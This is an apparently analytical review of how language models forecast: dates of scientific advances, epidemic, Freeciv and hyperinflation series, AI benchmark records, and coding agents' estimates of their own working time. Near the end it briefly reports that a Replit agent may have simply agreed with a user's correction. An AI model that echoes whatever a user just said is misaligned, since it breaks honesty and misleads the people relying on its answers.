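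Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, point out that tournaments often score a forecast as soon as the event happens. Forecasters who prefer rewards now to rewards later then gain by overstating the chance that it happens soon. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, including a 20% chance of happening early, and a forecaster values an early reward one and a half times as much as a late one. Under the Brier score, the best probability to report is

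(0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.545

So the forecaster does best by reporting about 55% instead of the true 50%. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in Metaculus data that forecasters respond to this incentive. A model that gives later dates than tournament forecasters could therefore be closer to the truth.

### A test that would settle the matter

A fair test needs a list of possible advances written before anyone knows which will happen. Experts could draw up 300 targets from research proposals and review articles, each specific enough that a tester could check whether it had been reached. The tester would ask each model for the probability that each target is reached within 6, 12, 24 and 36 months, and later include all 300 in the results, even those nobody reached.

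In the worked example, a perfect forecaster would give each possible advance a 15%, 28%, 49% and 63% chance of arriving by the four deadlines. About 15, 28, 49 and 63 of the 100 possible advances would arrive by those deadlines, so the forecaster would no longer appear to predict advances too late. If a model underestimated the pace of science, its probabilities would add up to less than the number of advances that arrived.

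Separate deadlines also let testers start checking forecasts early. Lehmann's remedy for the selection effect is to count only forecasts whose deadlines have passed, so testers could check the six-month forecasts after six months. Checking the 36-month forecasts at that point would bring the selection effect back.

Testers could also score the whole set of probabilities at once. If G(t) is the probability a forecaster gives to the event happening by time t, T is the time it happens, and τ is the end of the test, the continuous ranked probability score is

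CRPS = ∫₀^τ [G(t) − 1(t ≥ T)]² dt

The term 1(t ≥ T) is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The score is the Brier score for the question "has it happened yet?", summed over every moment of the test. An advance that never arrives still counts, because the term stays at 0 until the end of the test and any probability placed on an earlier date worsens the score. As with the Brier score, you can't tell from this score alone whether a model expects advances too late.

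CUSP already includes some questions about the future. Several are about AI benchmarks, and one is about the highest temperature at which anyone will have reported superconductivity by December 2027. That question avoids the selection effect because it has an answer even if nobody breaks the record.

With older models, testers wouldn't have to wait for results. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 have cutoffs in late 2023, so testers could now check a list of targets from that year against three years of outcomes. They would have to use every target on the list, because choosing the memorable ones would favour those that came true.

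## Forecasts of growth that later stops

Models can overestimate change when numbers are already growing quickly, although dating scientific advances too late may suggest that they underestimate it. Given the start of an epidemic or an inflation crisis, some models continue the curve long past the point where the real growth stopped. In several tests, more capable models scored worse because of this.

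Some of the best tests use a strategy game, because testers can keep playing to see the outcome, and no model can have read about that outcome beforehand. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) of the Forecasting Research Institute had computer-controlled civilizations play Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization, for 60 turns. Language models then read a report on the state of the game and predicted quantities such as the size of a treasury 30 to 210 turns later. A companion study from May 2026 used such games, simulated epidemics and historical records to compare 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6.

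The companion study ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and compared this ranking with their forecasting accuracy. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable model always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse. In the game, more capable models tended to forecast better 30 turns ahead (+0.67) but worse 150 turns ahead (−0.36) and 210 turns ahead (−0.42).

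Treasuries are the clearest example. In one report, a civilization's gold rose from 50 to 279 over the first 60 turns, with three quarters of the increase in the second half of that period. But in 91% of the games, the treasury later fell by more than 40% from its peak. At the two longest horizons, about half of the treasuries were below the forecast's 10th percentile, which only one outcome in ten should fall below.

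Territory, population and the number of cities also shrank in many games, and their correlations at the longest horizon were negative (−0.36, −0.12 and −0.10). The correlation was positive for the number of technologies (+0.22), which can't fall, and for the overall score (+0.12). Only the treasury correlation (−0.46) was individually statistically significant.

### Scoring a whole range of outcomes

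The models gave five percentiles for each quantity: the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th. The researchers scored them with the continuous ranked probability score, as testers could also do for the dates of scientific advances. For a forecast made of percentiles, a simple approximation gives each percentile its own penalty. If a model puts the percentile *a* (0.9 for the 90th) at the value *q*, and the outcome is *y*, then

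penalty = a × (y − q) if the outcome is above q

penalty = (1 − a) × (q − y) if the outcome is below q

The score is twice the average penalty, and lower is better. Suppose two forecasters predict the number of measles cases in a given week, and there turn out to be 300.

| Percentile | Steady forecast | Penalty | Steep forecast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 25th | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
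| 50th | 200 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| 75th | 500 | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| 90th | 1,000 | 70 | 10,000 | 970 |
| Score | | 98 | | 458 |

The steep forecast scores almost five times worse, entirely because of its 90th percentile. A yes-or-no question can fail to show this difference. If a tester asks whether there will be more than 500 cases, both forecasters give a probability of 25% and get the same Brier score, because 1,000 cases and 10,000 cases both count as a yes.

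The companion study found this difference in the models' own forecasts. For the four game quantities that often shrink, the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.51 when the researchers scored the whole range. When they converted the same percentiles into probabilities of exceeding a typical value and calculated Brier scores, the correlation was +0.50. For measles, they tried nine thresholds, from low to high case counts, and the more capable models did better at every one.

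The more capable models were better at judging whether a number would pass a given level but worse at putting a limit on how far it might go. The yes-or-no questions in KalshiBench and ForecastBench can easily miss this weakness. For a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare, the weakness could matter more than the improvement.

### Accelerating growth and straight lines

To find out what causes the effect, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics. Each day, the number of new infections depended on how many people were infectious and how many could still catch the disease. Growth therefore started nearly exponential and slowed as fewer people remained to infect. Between day 70 and day 149, a simulated intervention also cut transmission by 30% to 70%. The models received only the first 60 days, as an unlabeled list of numbers, and forecast up to 210 days ahead.

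For comparison, the researchers made series that grew in a straight line before dropping. The table shows the correlations between capability and accuracy for these series and for the main historical records.

| Series | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Covid-19, 60 country series | −0.51 |
| Measles, 1,339 seasons, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Straight-line growth with a temporary drop | +0.61 |
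| Straight-line growth with a permanent drop | +0.70 |

A drop alone therefore doesn't make the more capable models worse, and the researchers conclude that accelerating growth is the cause. They also found the effect in house prices in 19 American cities and in 12 episodes of hyperinflation, but these samples are small, so they treat the results only as a sign of the effect's direction. The effect did not appear for influenza, which also rises quickly and then falls, so it doesn't occur in all epidemics.

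The arithmetic of growth may explain much of the contrast. The slowest simulated epidemics initially grew about 5% a day. At that rate, infections multiply by about four in 30 days and by about 28,000 in 210 days. A straight line that starts at 100 and rises by five a day reaches only 1,150 after 210 days. A model could therefore extend both trends in the same way and make a far larger error on the epidemic than on the line.

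The researchers did not test series in which growth keeps accelerating. On such a series, following the trend would be correct, and the more capable models might well do best.

### Where the error lies

The more capable models mainly added much higher outcomes to their ranges. In the game, the gap between their 50th and 90th percentiles was wider (a correlation of +0.75 with capability), while the share of outcomes below their 10th percentile hardly depended on capability (+0.01). They still included low outcomes and had not become more certain of a single steep path.

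A separate experiment with Meta's Llama 3.1 tested the effects of model size and post-training. The researchers gave base and post-trained versions of two sizes the same 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight lines, and had each model continue the numbers ten times. The table gives the median score 210 days ahead. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Epidemics | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, base | 190 | 5.3 |
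| 70 billion parameters, post-trained | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405 billion parameters, base | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion parameters, post-trained | 23,000 | 5.4 |

Larger size and post-training both made the epidemic forecasts worse. In the larger model, post-training made the score at least ten times worse for 63% of the epidemics. As with Gemini's doubts about the date, the pre-training text can't be the whole explanation. However, post-training might have hurt the forecasts partly because continuing a bare list of numbers is an odd task for an assistant.

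### Measles forecasts that were mostly too low

The models usually predicted too little measles. Averaged across the models, 90% of outcomes sixteen weeks ahead were above the median forecast, and 79% were above the 90th percentile, compared with the 10% expected from well-calibrated forecasts.

The two forecasters in the worked example show how this is possible. Suppose there are 1,500 cases in each of eight seasons and 300 in each of the other two. The steady forecaster's 90th percentile of 1,000 is too low in eight of the ten seasons, but its average penalty is only 374. The steep forecaster's 10,000 is never too low, but its average penalty is 874. The penalty depends on how far off a forecast is, so a forecast that is always much too high can receive a larger penalty than one that is usually slightly too low.

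The more capable models therefore moved in the right direction by raising their upper percentiles, and their 90th percentiles came closer to covering nine outcomes in ten. They scored worse because some of their forecasts were far too high, and a few such forecasts can determine a model's average score. On measles, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4.1 Fast had average scores above 100,000 cases, compared with about 400 for three older Mistral models. Without the Mistral models, the correlation 16 weeks ahead weakens from −0.40 to −0.20 and is no longer statistically significant.

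In a larger follow-up in November, *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models, including several more capable than any in the May comparison, on new Freeciv games. They replayed each game 1,000 times from turn 60 to compare each forecast with the full range of possible outcomes instead of just one. This time the more capable models made better range forecasts at every horizon, with an overall correlation of +0.59.

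The shorter horizons don't explain the change, because the November forecasts went up to 150 turns ahead, and the May correlation was already −0.36 at that horizon. The choice of quantities may explain some of it, because the November range forecasts left out treasuries, which had produced the strongest effect. Without treasuries, the May correlation for the other three quantities that often shrink was only −0.26 at the longest horizon and not statistically significant. The newer models may also forecast better.

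Lee and colleagues found a different error in November, and every model made it when forecasting measles. The table shows how often outcomes were above the models' 75th percentile, which should happen at most 25% of the time.

| Forecast | Near horizon | Far horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Freeciv, 30 and 150 turns ahead | 59% | 56% |
| Measles, 2 and 20 weeks ahead | 60% | 82% |

For both, the upper part of the forecast range was too low, which looks like an underestimate of change. At 150 turns, this was true for eight of the nine kinds of quantity in the game. The exception was the number of wonders, the great buildings that civilizations race to complete, where only 8% of outcomes were above the 75th percentile.

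### What naming the numbers changes

Most of these series had no labels, and rising numbers alone don't show that a series tracks a disease, which must eventually run out of people to infect. When the May researchers named the subject, the negative link between capability and accuracy disappeared for Covid-19 and weakened for house prices, measles and the simulated epidemics, but naming the subject did not help for hyperinflation.

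The models could recall these crises. The researchers asked four of the models what was happening to the economy in each of the 12 places and periods, and 46 of the 48 answers described the inflation crisis. The other two answers were about Indonesia from 1993 to 1997 and correctly described the boom before its currency collapsed.

In one forecast, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility that turned out to be right but gave it almost no weight. Asked to continue a series from Brazil for 1985 to 1989, it wrote that currency reform could stabilize prices and that this added some uncertainty on the low side. It then wrote "But following the trend" and gave median forecasts about seven million times higher than the eventual outcome.

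Covid-19 may be a special case. Every model in the comparison whose training data covered the pandemic could have memorized roughly how the waves ended, so the improvement might come from memorization rather than a better ability to forecast epidemics. But the training data also covered Brazil, and the models' forecasts there were still poor.

Naming the disease may even have made the low forecasts for measles worse. On a smaller set of matched series, Lee and colleagues found that 86% of outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the forecast's 75th percentile without a label, compared with 92% with one. A label can therefore make absurdly high forecasts less likely and still leave a model's forecasts too low.

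Telling a model the mechanism seems to improve its forecasts more than telling it a name. In another November test, Lee and colleagues simulated epidemics among 5,000 people and told the models the disease's parameters and the number of infections so far. The more capable models forecast these epidemics better (+0.75), although only 7 of the 24 models beat the standard epidemic equations. The models had much less opportunity to go wrong in this test, because the forecasts covered 20 and 40 days and the population of 5,000 set an obvious ceiling.

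### Series chosen because they broke

The May researchers chose the house prices, the hyperinflation episodes and the Covid-19 series because the growth had already ended. This creates a selection effect in the opposite direction to the one in the tests on scientific advances. Suppose 100 prices are rising quickly, and 80 keep rising while 20 collapse. A perfectly calibrated forecaster that can't tell which will collapse gives each a 20% chance of collapsing, so its median forecast is continued growth. If a tester later collects only the 20 collapses, every outcome will be below that median, and the forecaster will seem to extend every trend too far.

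The selection can also make better forecasters look worse. A model that reads the trend accurately will do well on the 80 prices that kept rising, but the test leaves those out. On the 20 that didn't, it will do worse than a model that barely detects the trend. The selection can't explain a median seven million times too high, but it makes the correlations for these series poor evidence of how often models extend trends too far in ordinary use.

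The measles data are better in this respect, because the researchers did not pick seasons for how they ended. They used weekly counts from American states between 1928 and 1962, before there was a vaccine. But they kept only seasons that peaked above 50 cases, and they looked at the whole season to choose a starting point before the peak for each forecast. A forecaster at the time would not have known that the peak was still to come. This choice of starting points may partly explain why 82% of outcomes were above the 75th percentile.

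The Freeciv results avoid both problems because the researchers fixed the forecast at turn 60, whatever happened later. These results are also the most mixed, with forecasts too high for treasuries in May and too low for most other quantities in November.

### Trends and events without a trend

These results rule out the idea that models just predict that numbers will stay where they are. Heavy reliance on whatever pattern the prompt contains could explain both these results and the late dates that models give for scientific advances. A model may extend the trend in a table of rising prices too far, but when a question about an undiscovered drug gives it no trend to extend, it may fall back on the fact that the discovery hasn't happened so far. This is only a hypothesis, because nobody has tested both kinds of question on the same models with the same subject matter.

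The November games partly support this. At turn 60, civilizations had hardly begun to capture or destroy each other's cities, so the report gave little sign of later wars. Captures then became common, and outcomes were above the forecasts' 75th percentile too often. But outcomes for the number of technologies were also above the 75th percentile too often, even though that number had been rising steadily in the report.

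A broader version of the hypothesis would also cover the technologies. Models may forecast that growth will continue at its current rate, which makes their forecasts too low when growth speeds up and too high when it slows or stops. "No change" can mean that a quantity stays the same or that its growth rate does. A forecast of endless hyperinflation looks extreme, but it assumes no change in the second sense.

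Other results from November fit neither version well. In Micropolis, an open-source release of the city-building game SimCity, all 24 models overestimated the probability of rare events such as disasters. Their average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, while the true average was 1.5%. In Freeciv, they underestimated the probability of near-certain events so badly that every model scored worse than it would have by always forecasting 50%. The researchers picked both groups of events by their true probabilities, so a model that couldn't tell likely events from unlikely ones would make both errors without any bias for or against change.

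Lee and colleagues ran a more direct test in Micropolis by removing the table of past values from the prompt, leaving only the current state of the city and a list of events. The models' errors grew by about three quarters. Past values are therefore useful when growth is fairly steady, and telling models to ignore trends would probably make many forecasts worse.

To test the hypothesis properly, researchers could ask a model to forecast the same future event with and without a table of past progress, and include cases where progress continued, sped up and stopped. If the table moved forecasts from too late to too early, the bias would come more from the prompt than from the age of the training text. The format would then also matter for forecasts of AI progress, since people often present that progress as a rising curve.

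## Forecasts of progress in AI

AI companies test most new models on the same few benchmarks, so forecasters usually have a rising series of scores to start from. Wu and colleagues used such scores in CUSP's open forecasts, whose outcomes nobody knew in advance. In spring 2026 they gave the same six models the April 2026 record on several benchmarks and asked them to predict the record in October 2026, April 2027 and October 2027. The October 2026 forecasts can now be compared with later scores.

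### What the models expected by October 2026

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-level questions on many subjects. Models answer them with or without tools such as web search. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and MMMLU tests general knowledge in several languages.

| | HLE, no tools | HLE, with tools | GPQA Diamond | MMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record in April 2026 | 56.8% | 64.7% | 94.6% | 92.6% |
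| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 74% | 96.2% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 71% | 96.5% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59% | 69.5% | 96% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | 71% | 96.2% | 94.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68% | 75% | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 68% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Average forecast | 62.7% | 71.4% | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| Best later score | 59% (Aug) | 70.0% (Oct) | 96.0% (Sep) | – |

The 59% is Claude Mythos 5's score in AnotherWrapper's *Humanity's Last Exam (No Tools)*, and the 70.0% is Kimi K3.1 Pro's in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. The GPQA score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which doesn't give a score for MMMLU.

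These forecasts don't show an underestimate of AI progress. The average forecast for GPQA Diamond was almost exactly right, and the one for HLE with tools was 1.4 points too high. A forecast of no change would have been 1.4 points too low on GPQA and 5.3 points too low on HLE with tools. On HLE without tools, the best score in August was still 3.7 points below the average forecast for October.

The true records may be higher, because leaderboards leave models out. For example, the second-best score on LLM Reference's list is 63.9%, but OpenAI gives 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. It is also easy to forecast a score six months ahead by adding a few points to a known one. GPT-4o's training data end before HLE existed, yet its forecast of 68% with tools was only two points too low.

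The longer forecasts will be a harder test, because the models predict that progress will slow. For HLE without tools, their average forecast rises by 5.9 points in the first six months, 4.0 in the next six and 1.2 in the last six. Some forecasts are also impossible, because a record can't fall. DeepSeek R1 predicts a record of 64% in April 2027 and 62% in October 2027, and gpt-oss-20b also predicts a fall for HLE with tools.

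By then, fewer companies may be reporting these scores. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE in its index of several benchmarks with a refined version of 1,000 questions. Such changes can also break a trend. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on an earlier version of the index and 57 on the new one, so a chart that joined the two would show a drop even though the model was the same.

### Forecasts that missed in each direction

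The example that Wu and colleagues highlight does suggest an underestimate. They told the models that the record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of agents that operate a computer, was 79.6% in April 2026, and asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the six models had predicted.

One example is weak evidence, and this one is subject to the selection effect that Lehmann described. The researchers could only report an outcome that was already known, and if progress on another benchmark had stalled, the forecasting question about it would still be open.

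GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake on one of CUSP's questions about the past. The question was whether any AI system would score 90% or more on Aider Polyglot, a test of code editing, by June 2025. GPT-5.4 could search the whole web and found top scores of about 85%. It still answered "yes", reasoning that progress was so fast that 90% was "more likely than not". It should have looked for a result instead of extending a trend. This was one of the questions for which GPT-4o had raised the threshold to make the answer "no".

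The models averaged 64% correct on yes-or-no questions about AI benchmarks, compared with about 50% on questions about science in general. Benchmark questions may be easier because a model can use rough information about current scores to tell a likely threshold from an unlikely one.

### What human forecasters got wrong

Models also learn from what people wrote about AI, including many forecasts that were too low. In mid-2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted scores for June 2022. *Language models surprised us* reports that the forecasters expected the record on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, to rise from 44% to 57%, but it reached 68%. On the mathematics test MATH, they expected 13% and considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the actual score was 50%.

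The MATH result depended on a single paper that came out one day before the deadline. The best published score before it was about 7%, so if the paper had appeared two days later, the forecast would have looked too high. The forecasters expected 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly optimistic, so they were wrong mainly about how soon the jump would come.

Steinhardt's own forecasts improved after that. In 2022 he gave ranges for July 2023, and the outcomes fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU, both near the middle. AI experts surveyed in 2016 overestimated the speed of progress in games and robotics but underestimated it in language and programming. They expected AI to write Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort around 2026, but it did so in 2021.

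Whether a model that copied human forecasts would underestimate change therefore depends on which forecasts it copied. Forecasters overestimated AI progress in 2025, and the people in Spiro's data gave technology events too high a probability before ChatGPT's release.

Wu and colleagues also compared people with GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI, giving both the same evidence from before GPT-4o's cutoff. People got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and had a better date score (0.65 to 0.54). But the people answered after many of the advances had happened. The researchers told them to skip any they recognized, but they had still seen AI improve since 2023, and this may explain part of their advantage.

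### Why trends mislead

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. METR originally found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that the same data fitted a levelling-off just as well. They used 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

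h(t) = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here h is the time horizon, C is its ceiling, k sets the speed of growth and m is the date of fastest growth. The fit put m at June 6, 2025, which was already in the past. The curve is at half its ceiling on that date, so the time horizon could never more than double after that. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and probably between 1.3 and 1.8 hours by June, which implies a ceiling of around three hours.

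In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). METR used new, harder tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the change in tasks is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference.

Ge and colleagues did not present their curve as a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They also fitted a version that treats training for step-by-step reasoning as a separate technology, which grows fastest in June 2026. In that version, new breakthroughs could keep progress going.

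An S-curve is almost the same as an exponential long before its midpoint, so early data can't show where the ceiling is, and a few recent points have a large influence on the estimate. The old exponential would also have been too low, since doubling every seven months from one hour in March 2025 gives only about seven hours by November 2026. A model trained on text up to early 2026 could have learned both the seven-month doubling time and arguments that progress was about to level off.

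A high score can also make progress look slower than it is. The record on GPQA Diamond rose by only 1.4 points between April and September, but that removed about a quarter of the remaining errors. On HLE with tools, a larger rise of 5.3 points removed only 15% of the remaining errors.

### Why a missing ability is a poor guide

A low score can also hide progress, because steady improvement on each step of a task can look like a sudden jump in the score for the whole task. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its success on one step doesn't affect the others. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task 11% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time.

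OpenAI's launch table shows a jump of this size on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-6 Astra's run, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, a forecaster who took the 7.8% score as a sign that the ability was years away would have been badly wrong.

Erdil (2025) collects older examples in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could only do tasks for which a programmer could write out the rules. Deep learning, in which programs learn from examples, soon made that assumption obsolete. A 2016 Harvard Business Review table of what AI could do did not mention answering questions, programming or mathematics.

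Erdil accepts that extending a trend often works for tasks that AI can already do to some degree. For tasks it can't do at all, he prefers to reason from how difficult they are, using the human brain as a guide. For example, he assumes that finding an algorithm as good as the brain's will take somewhere between the computing developers have already used and the most that evolution could have used. That range spans 15 to 19 tenfold increases, each equally likely to be the one that succeeds. Developers' total computing might grow a thousandfold by 2030, which is three tenfold increases. This gives a chance of up to about 20% of finding the algorithm by then, which he halves to 10% to allow for errors in the model.

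This avoids tying the forecast to current AI, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that each tenfold increase is equally likely to be enough. Erdil's examples are also cases where AI later did what people had ruled out. A fair comparison would include abilities that people expected soon but took much longer, such as the robotics abilities that the 2016 experts expected too early.

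### Predicting the results of experiments

Progress in AI comes partly from many small experiments, and models can forecast their results too. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested this in October on eight old competitions from the website Kaggle, with tasks such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares.

For each task, the researchers started with a program that scored near the middle of the competition's leaderboard. Three AI models each proposed and carried out 12 changes to that program, half meant to improve the score and half meant to make it worse. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 added a second model and averaged the two sets of predictions, which cut the error from 0.432 to 0.361. Of the 288 changes, 269 gave usable results.

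Five models then received the task, the code, its current score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. To compare tasks, the researchers divided each change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task. They fitted a line to the predicted changes as a function of the actual ones. R² is the share of the variation that the line explains. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

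| Model | Direction right | R² | Predicted change per 1σ of actual change | Actual change per 1σ of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61σ | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57σ | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56σ | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25σ | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21σ | 0.62σ |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large changes. When the true change was 2σ, for example, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2σ on average.

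But a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show the same pattern. Large changes are partly due to things a forecaster can't know beforehand, so even good predictions will be too small for the largest changes. Testing calibration requires fitting a line that estimates the actual change from the predicted change. The slope of this line is R² divided by the slope the researchers reported, because the two slopes multiply to R². For Opus 5.5 it is 0.49 / 0.61, or 0.80, so when the model predicted a change of 1σ, the actual change was about 0.8σ on average. By this measure, all five models predicted changes that were too large.

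Neither slope shows whether a model is pessimistic about progress, because the ideas included changes for the worse. A pessimistic model would tend to predict scores that were too low, whatever the true change. The fitted lines pass close to zero for every model, which is evidence against pessimism. The models also weren't noticeably more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were.

Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 hardly improved. Results also varied a lot between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another. The tasks involve predicting small changes to familiar kinds of program, so doing well on them doesn't mean that a model can predict the next jump in AI.

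### Three explanations for a low forecast

A model may predict too little AI progress because its knowledge of AI is out of date. It might assume the best system in its training data is still the best, or doubt that newer ones exist, as Gemini 3 did with GPT-5. It may instead have learned pessimism from people who wrote about AI. Or it may be generally cautious and predict small changes on any subject.

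Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by having the same model forecast the same benchmark score from three different prompts. The first would contain only the question. The second would add the current record and recent scores. The third would include the same numbers but describe them as scores on an unnamed test, without mentioning AI.

| Cause of the low forecast | With current scores added | With AI no longer mentioned |
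|---|---|---|
| Old picture of AI | About right | About right |
| Pessimism copied from people | Still too low | About right |
| General caution | Still too low | Still too low |

The unnamed version would have to state the maximum score, since otherwise a model might extend the trend past 100%. The researchers would also need to choose the benchmarks before seeing the outcomes, and keep any on which progress later stalled.

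CUSP's open forecasts were roughly right for October 2026, so they provide no evidence that copied pessimism or general caution makes six-month forecasts too low. They can't show whether an outdated picture of AI would make them too low, because Wu and colleagues asked for these forecasts only with the current record provided.

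## Coding agents' estimates of their own working time

Programmers often report that a coding agent estimates hours or weeks for work it then finishes in minutes. A coding agent is a language model inside software, called a harness, that lets it edit files and run commands. Stark Insider (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, estimated 6 to 8 hours for a block of work and finished it in about 10 minutes. The article theorizes that the model learned its estimates from text about how long programming takes people. If so, old text is misleading the model about a recent change, the speed at which models like it can now work.

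In the forum thread *Implementation timeline accuracy*, a user of the coding service Replit told its agent that it was an AI and asked for a better estimate. The agent replied that it had been estimating for a human developer, gave a new estimate in minutes, and finished in half that time. Its explanation may be right, but models often agree with whatever correction a user has just made.

Anthropic seems to have noticed the problem. In a copy of its instructions posted online as *Claude Code System Prompt*, the company tells the model never to suggest timelines such as "this will take 2-3 weeks", a rule that hides the bad estimates without improving them.

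These stories can't show how large the usual error is. People share the most absurd cases, and an agent that writes "3 weeks" in a project plan may assume that a human team will carry it out. To test this properly, researchers have to ask the agent how long it will take to do a task itself, and then time its work.

### Timing the agents from outside

The LessWrong post *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, from August 2026, reports a test of how well coding agents estimate their own working time. The researchers gave Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness, 235 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from science questions to long software projects. They removed the benchmarks' time limits, asked each agent how many minutes a task would take, and timed its work with a clock the agent couldn't access. Over all 470 sessions, Fable overestimated its time about threefold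 and Sol about sevenfold.

The overestimates didn't shrink when the researchers counted only runs that scored at least 95%, so they don't seem to come from agents giving up early and finishing sooner than a sensible forecast would predict. In those runs, Fable overestimated its working time 3.1-fold (124 tasks) and Sol 9.9-fold (136 tasks). Sol's figure may have risen because the tasks an agent completes are probably shorter than the ones it fails, and both agents overestimated short tasks the most.

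Short tasks also inflate the average error through rounding. A third of the 235 tasks were exam questions from GPQA Diamond or Humanity's Last Exam. If an agent answers one in 20 seconds but rounds its forecast up to a minute, the forecast is three times too high. Even with these questions included, the average errors are far below the roughly 40-fold error in the Stark Insider story.

### An hour and a half for every task

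In an earlier experiment, the researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench. In each task, the agent gets a compiled program and its documentation, but no internet access, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The agents had to estimate their working time in the first line of their output and then do the work.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 99 min | 72 min |
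| Average working time | 85 min | 17.5 min |
| Range of working times | 10–177 min | 5–38 min |
| Overestimate | 1.16-fold | 4.12-fold |
| Forecasts within a factor of 1.5 | 64% | 1% |
| Slope | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Opus 4.8's estimates look much better, but the researchers argue that this was only luck. Both agents guessed roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, and Opus's runs happened to average 85 minutes.

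The slope measures how closely the forecasts follow the working times. It is the *b* in the line that best fits

log(forecast) = a + b × log(working time)

If the slope b is 0, the agent gives the same forecast however long the task takes, and if b is 1, its forecasts grow in proportion to the working times, though they could still all be double the actual times. At a slope of 0.24, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast only about 1.7 times as long (10^0.24). Opus's longest run took almost 18 times as long as its shortest, but its typical forecast only doubled over that range.

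A low slope doesn't prove that an agent ignores the task, however. As with predicting the results of machine learning experiments, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a slope below 1, because nobody can know beforehand which bugs will turn up. An agent with a slope of 0.24 could be forecasting well if working time is very unpredictable. GPT-5.5's forecasts were not much shorter than Opus's, although it worked only a fifth as long, and this is better evidence of a stock guess.

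In October, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) followed up the post with newer models and a revised set of 222 tasks. This time the agents made their forecasts and did the work in separate sessions.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Average overestimate | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 3-fold |
| Typical miss in either direction | 2.6-fold | 2.9-fold | 3.8-fold |
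| Slope | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median working time | 13 min | 10 min | 6 min |

These agents' slopes were near 1, so they clearly didn't give the same estimate for every task. But their tasks varied much more than ProgramBench's, and an agent can get a high slope just by distinguishing exam questions from software projects.

The last two rows show the same pattern as the earlier experiment. All three models had a median forecast of 15 minutes, and the one that worked longest looked the most accurate. Fable 5.1's small average error is therefore weak evidence that it estimates its own speed better than Sol does.

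### Do agents repeat human timescales?

To find out whose working time the agents were estimating, the researchers ran 4,100 sessions in which they changed only a few words of the question. They asked how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable 5's estimates for the human were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. By comparison, replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by only about 10%.

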